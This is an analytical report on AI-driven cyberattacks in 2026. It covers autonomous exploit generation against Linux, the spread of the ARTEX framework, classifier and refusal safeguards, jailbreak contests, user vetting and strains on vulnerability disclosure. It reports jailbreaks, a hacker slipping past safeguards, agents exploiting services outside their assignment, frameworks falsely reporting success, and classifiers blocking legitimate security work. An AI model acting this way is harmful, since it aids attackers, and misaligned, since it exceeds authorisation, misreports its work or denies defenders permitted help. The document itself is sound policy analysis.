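The whole run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for the model. The cost in each row is that total divided by the number that reached the stage, so the costs should not be added together. About 55% of the reproduced flaws led to an exploit that gave full control of the machine. The agents wrote exploits for another 291 flaws that leaked information.

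An attacker who wanted only one exploit could spend far less than $1.2 million. About 41% of the candidate flaws led to an exploit giving full control. If each candidate cost $526 and succeeded independently, an attacker could investigate five for about $2,600 and have a 93% chance of at least one working exploit. Real costs would be less predictable, because finding good places to look is part of the expense and similar flaws may succeed or fail together. The $2,600 also excludes the cost of building the system and the time people spent checking its results.

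These exploits are less powerful than readers might assume from the total. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the Linux machine as an ordinary user, perhaps after breaking into a website it hosts. An exploit then lets him take over the rest of the machine.

Even so, much of this goes beyond the search baseline. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. A skilled searcher might have found those discussions, but would still have had to recognise their importance and write the exploits. For the other two-thirds, there may have been no discussion to find. The agents also used at least ten exploitation techniques that OpenAI believed were new. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the same system writing patches for the 948 flaws, so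 the work was useful to defenders too.

Earlier tests show how quickly this ability appeared. Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 real flaws that agents must turn into exploits, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, or 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120. OpenAI's 55% in October isn't directly comparable, because its system chose which parts of Linux to examine and worked on different flaws.

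### AI-driven attacks on real organisations

Laboratory tests can't show whether attackers use these abilities, but two reports from November 2026 suggest that some do. Google found an AI framework exploiting already patched flaws without human input. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks from frameworks originally written for testing defences, most prominently Artex. These frameworks work faster than people do, search more exhaustively, and learn immediately from their failures. They are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

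Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found. Both statements could be true. Attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed about the same. Or the rise may have become clear only in November.

The NCSC did not say how large the rise was, and it can count only the attacks it recognises as AI-assisted. Noisy frameworks are easier to recognise than a person asking a chatbot for advice, so the total could be well above what it saw. Part of the increase could also come from investigators learning what to look for. The warning is good evidence that criminals are using agents against real organisations, but weak evidence of how many additional break-ins this has caused.

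### A faster way to public knowledge

One position is that AI mainly gives people quicker access to what is already public. The NCSC's November post largely supports this. It said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Google's example also involved patched flaws, which someone had already found and owners could have fixed.

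Even the more alarming incidents often involved simple methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A patient person could already have found many such passwords through Google in 2004.

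Supporters of this view can also point out that skilled attackers already had the knowledge and tools. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want. If so, the most useful response is to fix the weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

### Judgement and labour

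The opposing position is that a search engine returns documents, while an agent does the work that follows. Someone who searches for a flaw must decide whether it affects the target, adapt the exploit, understand the error when it fails and choose what to try next. An agent can do all of this at night on a thousand targets. The NCSC came close to this position in the same post when it said the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability" despite using nothing new.

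The Linux run and the institute's test are stronger evidence, because public information alone doesn't explain either result. A list of known methods would not have produced 948 exploits in 30 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had no web search, and the institute says it carried out original research.

Both sides mostly accept that current attacks use old flaws, but they disagree over how much this shows about AI. It is probably better evidence about the targets. An attacker with a powerful tool will still use a default password if one works, because that is easier than finding a zero-day. Old flaws would therefore remain common in attacks even if AI were capable of much more.

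By making attacks faster, AI can also expose companies that were protected because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time. For these companies, the claim that AI adds nothing new is true of the method but misleading about the risk.

The first position still gives better advice about defence. According to the NCSC, standard security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The second position better explains why attacks are likely to increase and why those measures have become more urgent. Neither justifies treating the 2024 results as a current estimate of uplift.

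### Help for novices, help for experts and autonomous attack

Much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one kind of help to draw conclusions about another.

| Kind of attack | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with AI advice | Meta's 31 novices | No significant uplift in 2024 |
| Novice running agent software | One student | Four of five contest tasks, often slowly |
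| Expert with AI | Meta's 31 experts and specialists' accounts | No gain in 2024, clear gains by 2025 |
| AI working alone | Zero Energy, Linux run and Google's report | Large and recent increase in ability |

The evidence on novices is the weakest and the oldest. The Hacker News reports that the security company VulnCheck thinks people now need little or no expertise to find flaws with AI. This is plausible given what the models can do alone, but it is an assessment rather than the result of an experiment with beginners. The NCSC's warning doesn't show whether novices can do this either, because the agency described what the frameworks did but not the skill of the people running them.

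The early signs that AI was becoming more useful to experts came from individual researchers. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in Linux's file-sharing code with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. He thought such models could make specialists significantly more efficient but were not about to replace them. He saw a reasonable chance that o3 could solve, or help solve, a problem that fitted into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. One expert's success doesn't show how much the models help experts on average, and people are less likely to write about attempts in which the model found nothing.

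The Linux run falls between expert help and autonomous attack. OpenAI's specialists designed the system and reviewed its output, while the agents did most of the work in between. A criminal group would need similar specialists to build such a system, but would then need fewer of them for each exploit.

The evidence of AI's ability is strongest for autonomous attacks, but this is also where there is the least evidence about real-world results. Autonomy also makes the difference between novices and experts less important, because if an agent can work from a one-sentence goal, a beginner can use much of the model's skill. The beginner still has to get access to a capable model without its safeguards, choose a target, avoid arrest and make money from the break-in. None of the tests measured whether beginners could do these things.

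This may be why some developers judge a model by what it can do without help. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. Neither criterion compares the model with a person using Google. According to Thesis9, OpenAI says both of its GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold.

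### What the search baseline can still measure

The search baseline is still useful for checking how much of an attack depended on public information. After an agent breaks into a test network, researchers can list each flaw and technique it used and ask people to find them by searching. If people find them all, withholding information from the model would probably have done little to prevent the attack, although making it refuse to act might still have helped. The model has contributed knowledge, as well as carrying out the attack, if people find none of them.

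Researchers can also give people with search engines the same target and goal as the agent, then compare the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose human testers cost $2,000 per attempt and half of them succeed, so each success costs $4,000. An agent that always succeeds for $168 is then about 24 times cheaper. This comparison can measure a difference in cost even when experts could have done the whole job without AI, which the original baseline would have counted as no uplift.

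A comparison with beginners has a different problem, because perhaps none would succeed. If 20 beginners with search engines attacked Zero Energy and all failed, the ratio between the agent's success rate and theirs would be undefined, but the difference would still be informative. Twenty failures would suggest a true success rate below about 14%, and the agent's 12 successes suggest one above about 78%, so the uplift would probably be at least 64 percentage points.

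It has also become harder to say what an attacker would have without AI. Google has shown AI-written answers above many of its search results since 2024, and the NCSC found attackers using cheap open-weight models. If one company withdraws its model, most attackers will switch to another model rather than go back to reading web pages.

A study of a single company's model therefore needs two comparisons. Suppose beginners break into a network 5% of the time with search alone, 60% with search and the best open-weight model, and 90% with search and a leading hosted model. AI adds 85 percentage points over search alone, but the hosted model adds only 30 over the open-weight model. Its maker could remove at most those 30 points by refusing to help.

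## 2023 to 2026: AI companies refuse requests, vet users and withdraw tools

AI companies have tried to limit what attackers gain from their models by refusing dangerous requests and restricting their strongest models to users they have vetted. Developers can also withdraw a tool after publishing it, as the developer of the AI attack framework ARTEX did in October 2026. All three controls have counterparts in the history of search, where results were mixed.

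### Two ways to refuse

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it trained the model to refuse malicious hacking requests. In this kind of training, people or other AI systems grade sample answers, giving high grades for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. Training then makes highly graded answers more likely. A model trained this way doesn't rely on a list of forbidden words, so it can refuse a request even if the wording wasn't in its training data, but it also refuses some harmless requests and helps with some harmful ones.

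AI companies also use classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests to a model and its answers. A classifier scores how dangerous an exchange looks, and the company blocks any exchange that scores above a threshold. The company can change the threshold without retraining the main model.

By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block hacking and other high-risk tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks them. Anthropic later published what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Most of the difficulty is with *dual-use* requests, which both attackers and defenders make.

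| Kind of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, testing industrial controllers | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
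| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating break-ins | Allow |

Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, and companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws. Anthropic expected to block both of these ordinary kinds of security work until it could limit access to "known good actors".

It also blocked some requests it considered harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company receives a million requests about security, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest stops 950 malicious requests and 19,980 innocent ones. If the company widens the margin by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it catches 99%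 but wrongly blocks 10%, it stops another 40 malicious requests and another 79,920 innocent ones, or about 2,000 innocent requests for each extra malicious one.

The real rates are hard to find. Anthropic's description of the classifiers doesn't include them, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no figures for either. It evidently expected some mistakes with security work. Before the release, it warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

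There is more evidence on how often people get past the safeguards with a *jailbreak*, an unusual way of prompting a model to do something its maker meant to block. SC Media reports that a public contest to break Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts. They produced no jailbreak that worked on everything, but two that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler. A private contest with 2,000 submissions produced none.

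Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a good result, but an attacker's chance can be higher than one in 50,000, because someone who learns a working technique from another person can skip the failed attempts. The public contest also took an estimated 1,000 hours, about six months' work for one person, and criminals as a group can spend far longer.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it, which Anthropic calls "discoverability". A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. The indexed Grok conversations had already shown how one person's success can spread to others.

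Safeguards performed much worse in one criminal case. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled and often gave vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten violations.

Both models are older than Fable 5 and Astra, so the case is weak evidence of how well current safeguards would work. Uren doesn't think it proves that safeguards are ineffective. He concludes more generally that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same unless someone knows the user's intent. Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because a request to test a server may be worded identically whether or not the server's owner has agreed to the test.

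### Judging the answer instead of the question

People can word a request for an exploit in many ways, just as the Santy worm's variants could reword their queries. Provos and colleagues proposed filtering by results for this reason, and the same reasoning favours classifiers that read a model's answers. An exploit also needs certain parts however the user described it, so a classifier has more to recognise in the exploit than in the request.

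Search engines have a large advantage over AI companies because Google could have tagged vulnerable pages before anyone searched for them. A model writes a new answer each time, so the company that makes it has nothing to tag in advance and must judge each answer as it appears. The company also usually can't tell from an exploit who owns the target.

Anthropic's rule on finding flaws comes closest to a filter on results. With Fable 5, it tried to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, while allowing it to find the rest. This applies the search baseline to a single answer and adds other AI models to the baseline. Anthropic illustrated the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have been serious, but would get the lowest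 rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The rule makes sense but must be hard to apply, because the classifier has to estimate what other companies' models could find, and the right answer changes whenever one of those companies releases a new model. Anthropic later relaxed the rule and now allows users at every level of access to look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1, though it kept a wide safety margin elsewhere because the model was better at hacking.

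AI companies can see much more about their users than a search company could. Google's CAPTCHA could not tell apart the people behind one internet address, but an AI company can usually connect requests to an account and read a whole conversation. This matters with agents because administrators also take most of the steps in an attack, such as listing the machines on a network, so a company can learn more from the sequence of requests than from any single one.

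OpenAI adjusts its refusals according to what it knows about an account. It trained Astra so that OpenAI could have it refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This can leave other users more freedom, but a defender whom OpenAI flags by mistake loses help with a wider range of ordinary work.

As with search worms, the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of success. An agent may still break in after fifty refusals if it can do those steps some other way, but one refusal at an essential step may end the attack. Refusals can therefore easily look more effective than they are, though nothing suggests that they backfire as blocking did in the Santy.C simulation. A company would learn more by counting how many attacks testers can complete from start to finish.

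### Checking the user

If a company can't tell from a request whether a user has good intentions, it can try to find out in other ways. Matherly had asked Shodan's heaviest users to explain their purpose, and Censys vetted researchers who wanted its data. AI companies, which had much more to withhold, began similar programmes in 2026.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports Anthropic's claim that the model can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic shared it with defenders through Project Glasswing, whose first members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got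 access. Membership therefore depended largely on how many people used an organisation's software, and Anthropic decided which organisations were important enough.

OpenAI wanted access to be as broad as possible without opening powerful hacking abilities to everyone. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and companies apply for their teams. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* explains that OpenAI compares this with banks' "know your customer" checks.

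By autumn OpenAI had two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and the more restricted Daybreak Red. It planned to give Astra's most advanced security features first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* directs new applicants to an enterprise form. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers.

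An attacker would gain a lot from getting access to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI credits it with the 948 Linux exploits, and Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, produced only 166 with the same system. But GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, which anyone can already use with safeguards. If somebody found a jailbreak for Astra that worked on every request, vetting GPT-6 Cyber's users would protect much less.

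Identity checks also don't establish that a user has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI has made progress on the related problem of keeping the model within the limits a user sets. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its assignment in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In 1,000 cases, that would reduce violations from about 55 to fewer than one. This helps a penetration tester, who could be prosecuted for breaking into the wrong company, but it doesn't help if the user had no right to set those limits.

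OpenAI says it has extra safeguards to keep the model within the user's authorisation, but a company can't easily verify what a client agreed to. A stricter approach would make users prove that they control a target, as Google does before it gives site owners private data about their pages. That would work for tests of live websites, but not for a researcher who downloads a program and looks for flaws in it on his own computer. Such research requires nobody's permission, and it is how people find many of the most important flaws.

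Malicious people can also get hold of vetted accounts. Criminals were already selling Shodan accounts, and an account with fewer refusals would presumably sell for more. An AI company can deal with this better than Censys could, because it can monitor how an account is used and close it. Censys could stop a malicious researcher from making new searches, but he kept whatever he had already downloaded.

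### Defenders who are left out

Critics object that vetting hurts small defenders and independent researchers most. A large software maker has lawyers, references and staff to handle an application, while an independent researcher may have only a record of past discoveries, and a student may not have that. Censys had struggled to vet applicants like these.

Fable 5's rules had the same effect because they blocked bug bounty work, which many independent researchers do for a living. Anthropic can reply that researchers still have a lot of help. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for anyone, and all versions are supposed to help with fixing known flaws, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. These tasks make up most of the work of a small company's security staff.

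It doesn't cover demonstrating a flaw to a sceptical software maker. The maker may dismiss a researcher who uses AI to find a flaw but can't write an exploit himself, as easily as Intel dismissed Niels Ferguson. Members of Glasswing or Daybreak Red don't have this problem.

The companies can also argue that people outside the programmes benefit from the fixes. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows with Mythos Preview and patches it, every Windows user gets the patch. Anthropic also offered usage credits and donations to open-source security groups, and small open-source projects produce much of the software that large companies depend on. This is a strong reply for ordinary companies, such as a dentist's office, because they need the patch but have no use for the exploit.

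The reply is weaker for products that no member of a programme makes or studies, and industrial controllers are the clearest example. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block security assessments of them. OpenAI has also refined the safeguards on both Daybreak levels to prevent help that could compromise industrial controls. These limits are understandable, since an attack on a water plant can endanger lives. But if they also stop legitimate tests, people trying to secure some of the worst-defended systems on the internet can't use the best tools.

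Individuals may also have to share their data to get access. OpenAI planned that, from 29 November 2026, it would use content from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and safeguards, even for users who had switched off the general setting that allows this. The reason is sound, because OpenAI needs examples of misuse to recognise it, but a researcher's sessions may contain details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

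No public figures seem to exist on how many legitimate applicants these programmes reject or how many attackers they keep out. Without them, it is impossible to say whether OpenAI's broader approach lets in more criminals than Anthropic's narrower one, or how many more flaws its users find.

### The removal of ARTEX

Refusals and vetting cannot control a program that people run on their own servers, such as ARTEX, a free penetration testing tool that a GitHub user called Autumn-27 released in July 2026. ARTEX directs several AI agents from a web console, and its operator chooses the language model it uses. Cisco Talos warns in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that such frameworks lower the skill attackers need and speed up break-ins.

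Attackers soon adopted ARTEX. Poireault (2026) reports in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* that the security company CrowdStrike linked the tool to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. Microsoft later linked it to a large break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft blamed the break-in on a group aligned with the Chinese state.

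On 8 October the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub and said it would no longer be open source. He denied any part in the attacks. GitHub's 2021 policy allows the site to restrict code during widespread abuse, but in this case the developer removed the code himself. An English translation went up on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, people had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation to use or modify. At one point in November, someone made a new copy about every two minutes.

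Researchers at the security company Intezer then looked for ARTEX consoles that anyone on the internet could reach. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that they found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. New consoles had risen from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

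The Hacker News concludes that removing the code sped up ARTEX's spread. The removal clearly didn't stop ARTEX, but the figures don't show that it helped ARTEX spread. The developer removed the code because attackers were abusing it, so he acted just as demand was growing, and publicity then increased. Microsoft's findings came out later in October, and on 30 October Google Threat Intelligence Group published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against such frameworks. India's computer emergency team issued a warning on 4 November. Some people who installed ARTEX that autumn probably learned of it from these warnings.

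ARTEX was also spreading quickly before the removal. Subtracting the later consoles from the total leaves 831 that appeared by 8 October. If July was no busier than August, at most about 90 of them had appeared by the end of August. The other 740 or so must have appeared in the five weeks before the removal, or roughly 140 a week.

That average is at least 14 times the August rate. If the number of new consoles per week had started at ten in late August and doubled every week, the total would have reached about 800 by 8 October, close to the actual figure. The same growth would have taken the weekly number past 900 in the second half of October even if the code had not been removed. The weekly number actually levelled off between 900 and 1,300. The removal may have slowed ARTEX somewhat, or most of the people who wanted it may already have had it. Nobody knows what would have happened if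 the code had stayed up.

### How many people were using ARTEX

Other counts are much lower than 8,427. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November. Poireault explains that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving around 815 that looked like separate installations.

| Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
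| Intezer, all consoles | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer, first seen after the removal | 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 |
| Intezer, consoles online | Final week | about 4,200 |
| Censys, consoles online | Early November | 1,465 |
| Censys, without the two blocks | Early November | about 815 |

Intezer's total includes every address where a console appeared over almost six months, while Censys counted the consoles visible to it at roughly one point in time. A fairer comparison is between Censys's 1,465 and the roughly 4,200 that Intezer found online in its final week. ARTEX kept spreading in the weeks between those counts, which probably explains part of the gap. A week-long count also includes consoles that were online for only a day or two.

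Intezer counted addresses, so it counted a console twice if the operator moved it to another server. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than eight days. An operator who moved one console to a new address every eight days from 8 October to 24 November would have been counted as having about six. The two blocks that Censys found also suggest that one operator can run hundreds of consoles. Neither count includes consoles that their owners kept off the public internet, as a careful attacker would.

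Many consoles belonged to researchers and penetration testers rather than criminals. Censys found another tool it considers a threat, such as a second AI attack framework or a program for controlling hijacked computers, on only 155 of the 1,465 machines (10.6%). That share is at best a rough guide to how many belonged to criminals, since penetration testers use many of the same tools and a criminal may run ARTEX alone.

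The translated copy accounts for less of the growth than its popularity on GitHub suggests. Among consoles whose language Intezer could identify, 80% used a Chinese version and 19% an English one. Most operators must therefore have had the original or a Chinese version based on it. Removing the translation on 8 October might have kept ARTEX from some English speakers, but the great majority of consoles would probably have appeared anyway.

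Copies of ARTEX survived its withdrawal, just as copies of shared ChatGPT conversations survived delisting. Withdrawal might have been more effective in August, when few people had the code. By October, the developer could stop supplying improvements but could not recall the copies people already had.

AI companies still have some influence over ARTEX because it needs a language model. The attackers in South Korea used it with Claude, so Anthropic could in principle refuse their requests or close their accounts. Poireault reports that agents run through ARTEX can carry out large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars, though they still fail and sometimes falsely report success. Operators who lose access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, but their agents may then fail more often for the same money.

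### What a few months' delay is worth

How much someone loses by switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one depends on the gap in capability between them. The most careful public estimate of that gap is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, which compared open-weight models with earlier hosted ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

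The estimate for networks is less certain because AISI had only a few networks. AISI also warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the large improvement that hosted models made in April 2026. But it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may have been a little smaller.

The most recent official forecast comes from Britain's NCSC. In December, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responded to the test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network. According to KBY Technologies, the agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI's range of four to seven months gives similar dates. Open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November,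 between March and June.

Once open-weight models are released, nobody can withdraw them, and AISI says that people with the files can often reverse refusal training easily. Attackers who wait for these models also pay less. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far.

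Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on improving security. He is probably right that any particular ability will eventually spread. But the delay starts again with each new hosted model, so attackers who rely on open-weight models remain several months behind.

AI models can improve greatly within several months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the hardened network, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months later, succeeded. If open-weight models stay at least four months behind, refusals can keep an improvement of that size from most criminals for that long. Refusals don't protect against a government that has a comparable model of its own.

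Software makers can make the best use of the delay because they can find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers have the same tools, and some are already doing so. Martin reported in November that the head of the NCSC had said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

How much a delay helps software users depends on how quickly they install updates. Suppose hosted models lead by five months and software makers release their patches at the start of that period. A company that updates half of its remaining machines each month would update 97% of them in that time. Owners of servers running the file-transfer product Cleo normally upgraded about 1.9% a month, and at that rate only 9% of the servers would be updated. A seven-month delay would raise this to 13%. Slow owners would gain far more from updating faster than from any extra time AI companies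 could give them.

Some owners gain almost nothing from the delay, because attackers don't need the newest models to attack them. Uren thinks the hacker who attacked at least 14 companies could have automated the work just as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own computers. A bank with well-maintained systems may be safer while the strongest models refuse to help criminals, but a water utility whose controller still has its factory password is about as exposed as it was before those models existed.

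## 2026: disclosure and patching when AI finds the flaws

The delay that AI companies gain by refusing requests and vetting users helps only if people use it to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. For the first two steps, researchers and software makers rely on coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Most of its rules were settled between 2000 and 2021, when few people could find a serious flaw in well-tested software, but in 2026 AI systems were finding thousands of them.

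### What coordinated disclosure assumes

An *embargo* is the period when everyone who knows about a flaw keeps quiet. It protects users as long as no attacker finds the flaw independently, which was reasonable to assume when few people were looking. Suppose each person who examines a program has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw before the embargo ends. The chance that at least one person finds it is about 5% if five people are looking and about 63% if 100 are.

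AI lets more people search for flaws competently and probably raises each person's chance of finding one. People who run the same model on the same code are also likely to find the same flaws. The 2017 estimates of the yearly rediscovery rate, which range from 5.7% to 20%, are therefore probably too low for software that many people now examine with AI.

The maker also needs enough time to write a fix. A 90-day deadline suits a maker who receives a few reports at a time. If a team that can fix 10 flaws a month receives 100 at once, 70 will still be open at the deadline, and publishing them would mostly help attackers.

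Users need time to install a patch before attackers work out what it fixed. This is especially hard for open-source projects, which often write and discuss fixes in public before users can install them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective. He wants projects to write and release patches faster.

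Software makers could once disguise what a patch fixed. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into internet addresses, and several makers released patches together. Moussouris (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell* that it took some skill to work out the flaw from these patches. Even so, a security company accidentally published the details 13 days later. This kind of disguise is much less effective against an AI system that can compare two versions of a program in minutes.

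### Deadlines at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's Project Zero still gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they do, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details, a delay it added in 2021. In July 2025 it began a trial of also publicly naming the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, since they often learn of a fix late. The trial also covered flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system.

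When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers had not yet patched most of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of documents describing some of them. Anyone can later check a document against its fingerprint, so Anthropic could prove what it had known without revealing the flaws early. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

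OpenAI has no fixed disclosure deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maker can't be reached or seems unlikely to act.

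Leaving the publication date open avoids publicizing dozens of flaws that an overworked team hasn't had time to fix. It also reduces the pressure to patch, since Arora and colleagues found that makers released patches much faster once a flaw was public. A large company that answers politely and does little could delay publication for a long time, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because OpenAI decides whether the maker has been diligent enough.

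A fixed deadline seems right for a large company with a security department. Small projects need something else, such as a limit on how many reports they get at once. OpenAI moved some way towards this in October 2026 with a five-stage response plan, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Under the plan, the people who maintain a project's code decide who learns of a flaw first. They know best who distributes their software, but choosing whom to tell gives them another job during an emergency.

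### The load on maintainers

Many maintainers are volunteers, and they need far longer to check a report than someone needs to generate one with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had described genuine flaws. He ended the project's cash rewards in January 2026. But in September 2025 the project fixed dozens of real bugs that one researcher had found with AI tools, so maintainers can't simply discard AI-written reports.

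According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the programming language's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for every published flaw. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

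Duplicate reports are at least useful as a warning. If three people report the same flaw within two weeks, an attacker may well have found it too, and maintainers should probably shorten the embargo.

At OpenAI, a security engineer checks every flaw that the company's automated systems find before the company reports it, and where possible the report includes a way to reproduce the flaw. If everyone who used AI to look for flaws did this, maintainers would receive far fewer bad reports, though they would still have to fix the real flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, notes that PHP's bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that big technology companies fail to pay their share.

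### PHP2Shell

PHP runs about 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

A foundation developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, after an outside audit. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The developers suspected that someone might exploit this but could not find a way. Every fix they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

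Earlier in 2026, the foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos, but it says only the reports it received in August made the full danger clear. On 11 August the security company Calif reported a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif was auditing PHP for an OpenAI programme and had used GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation says OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August.

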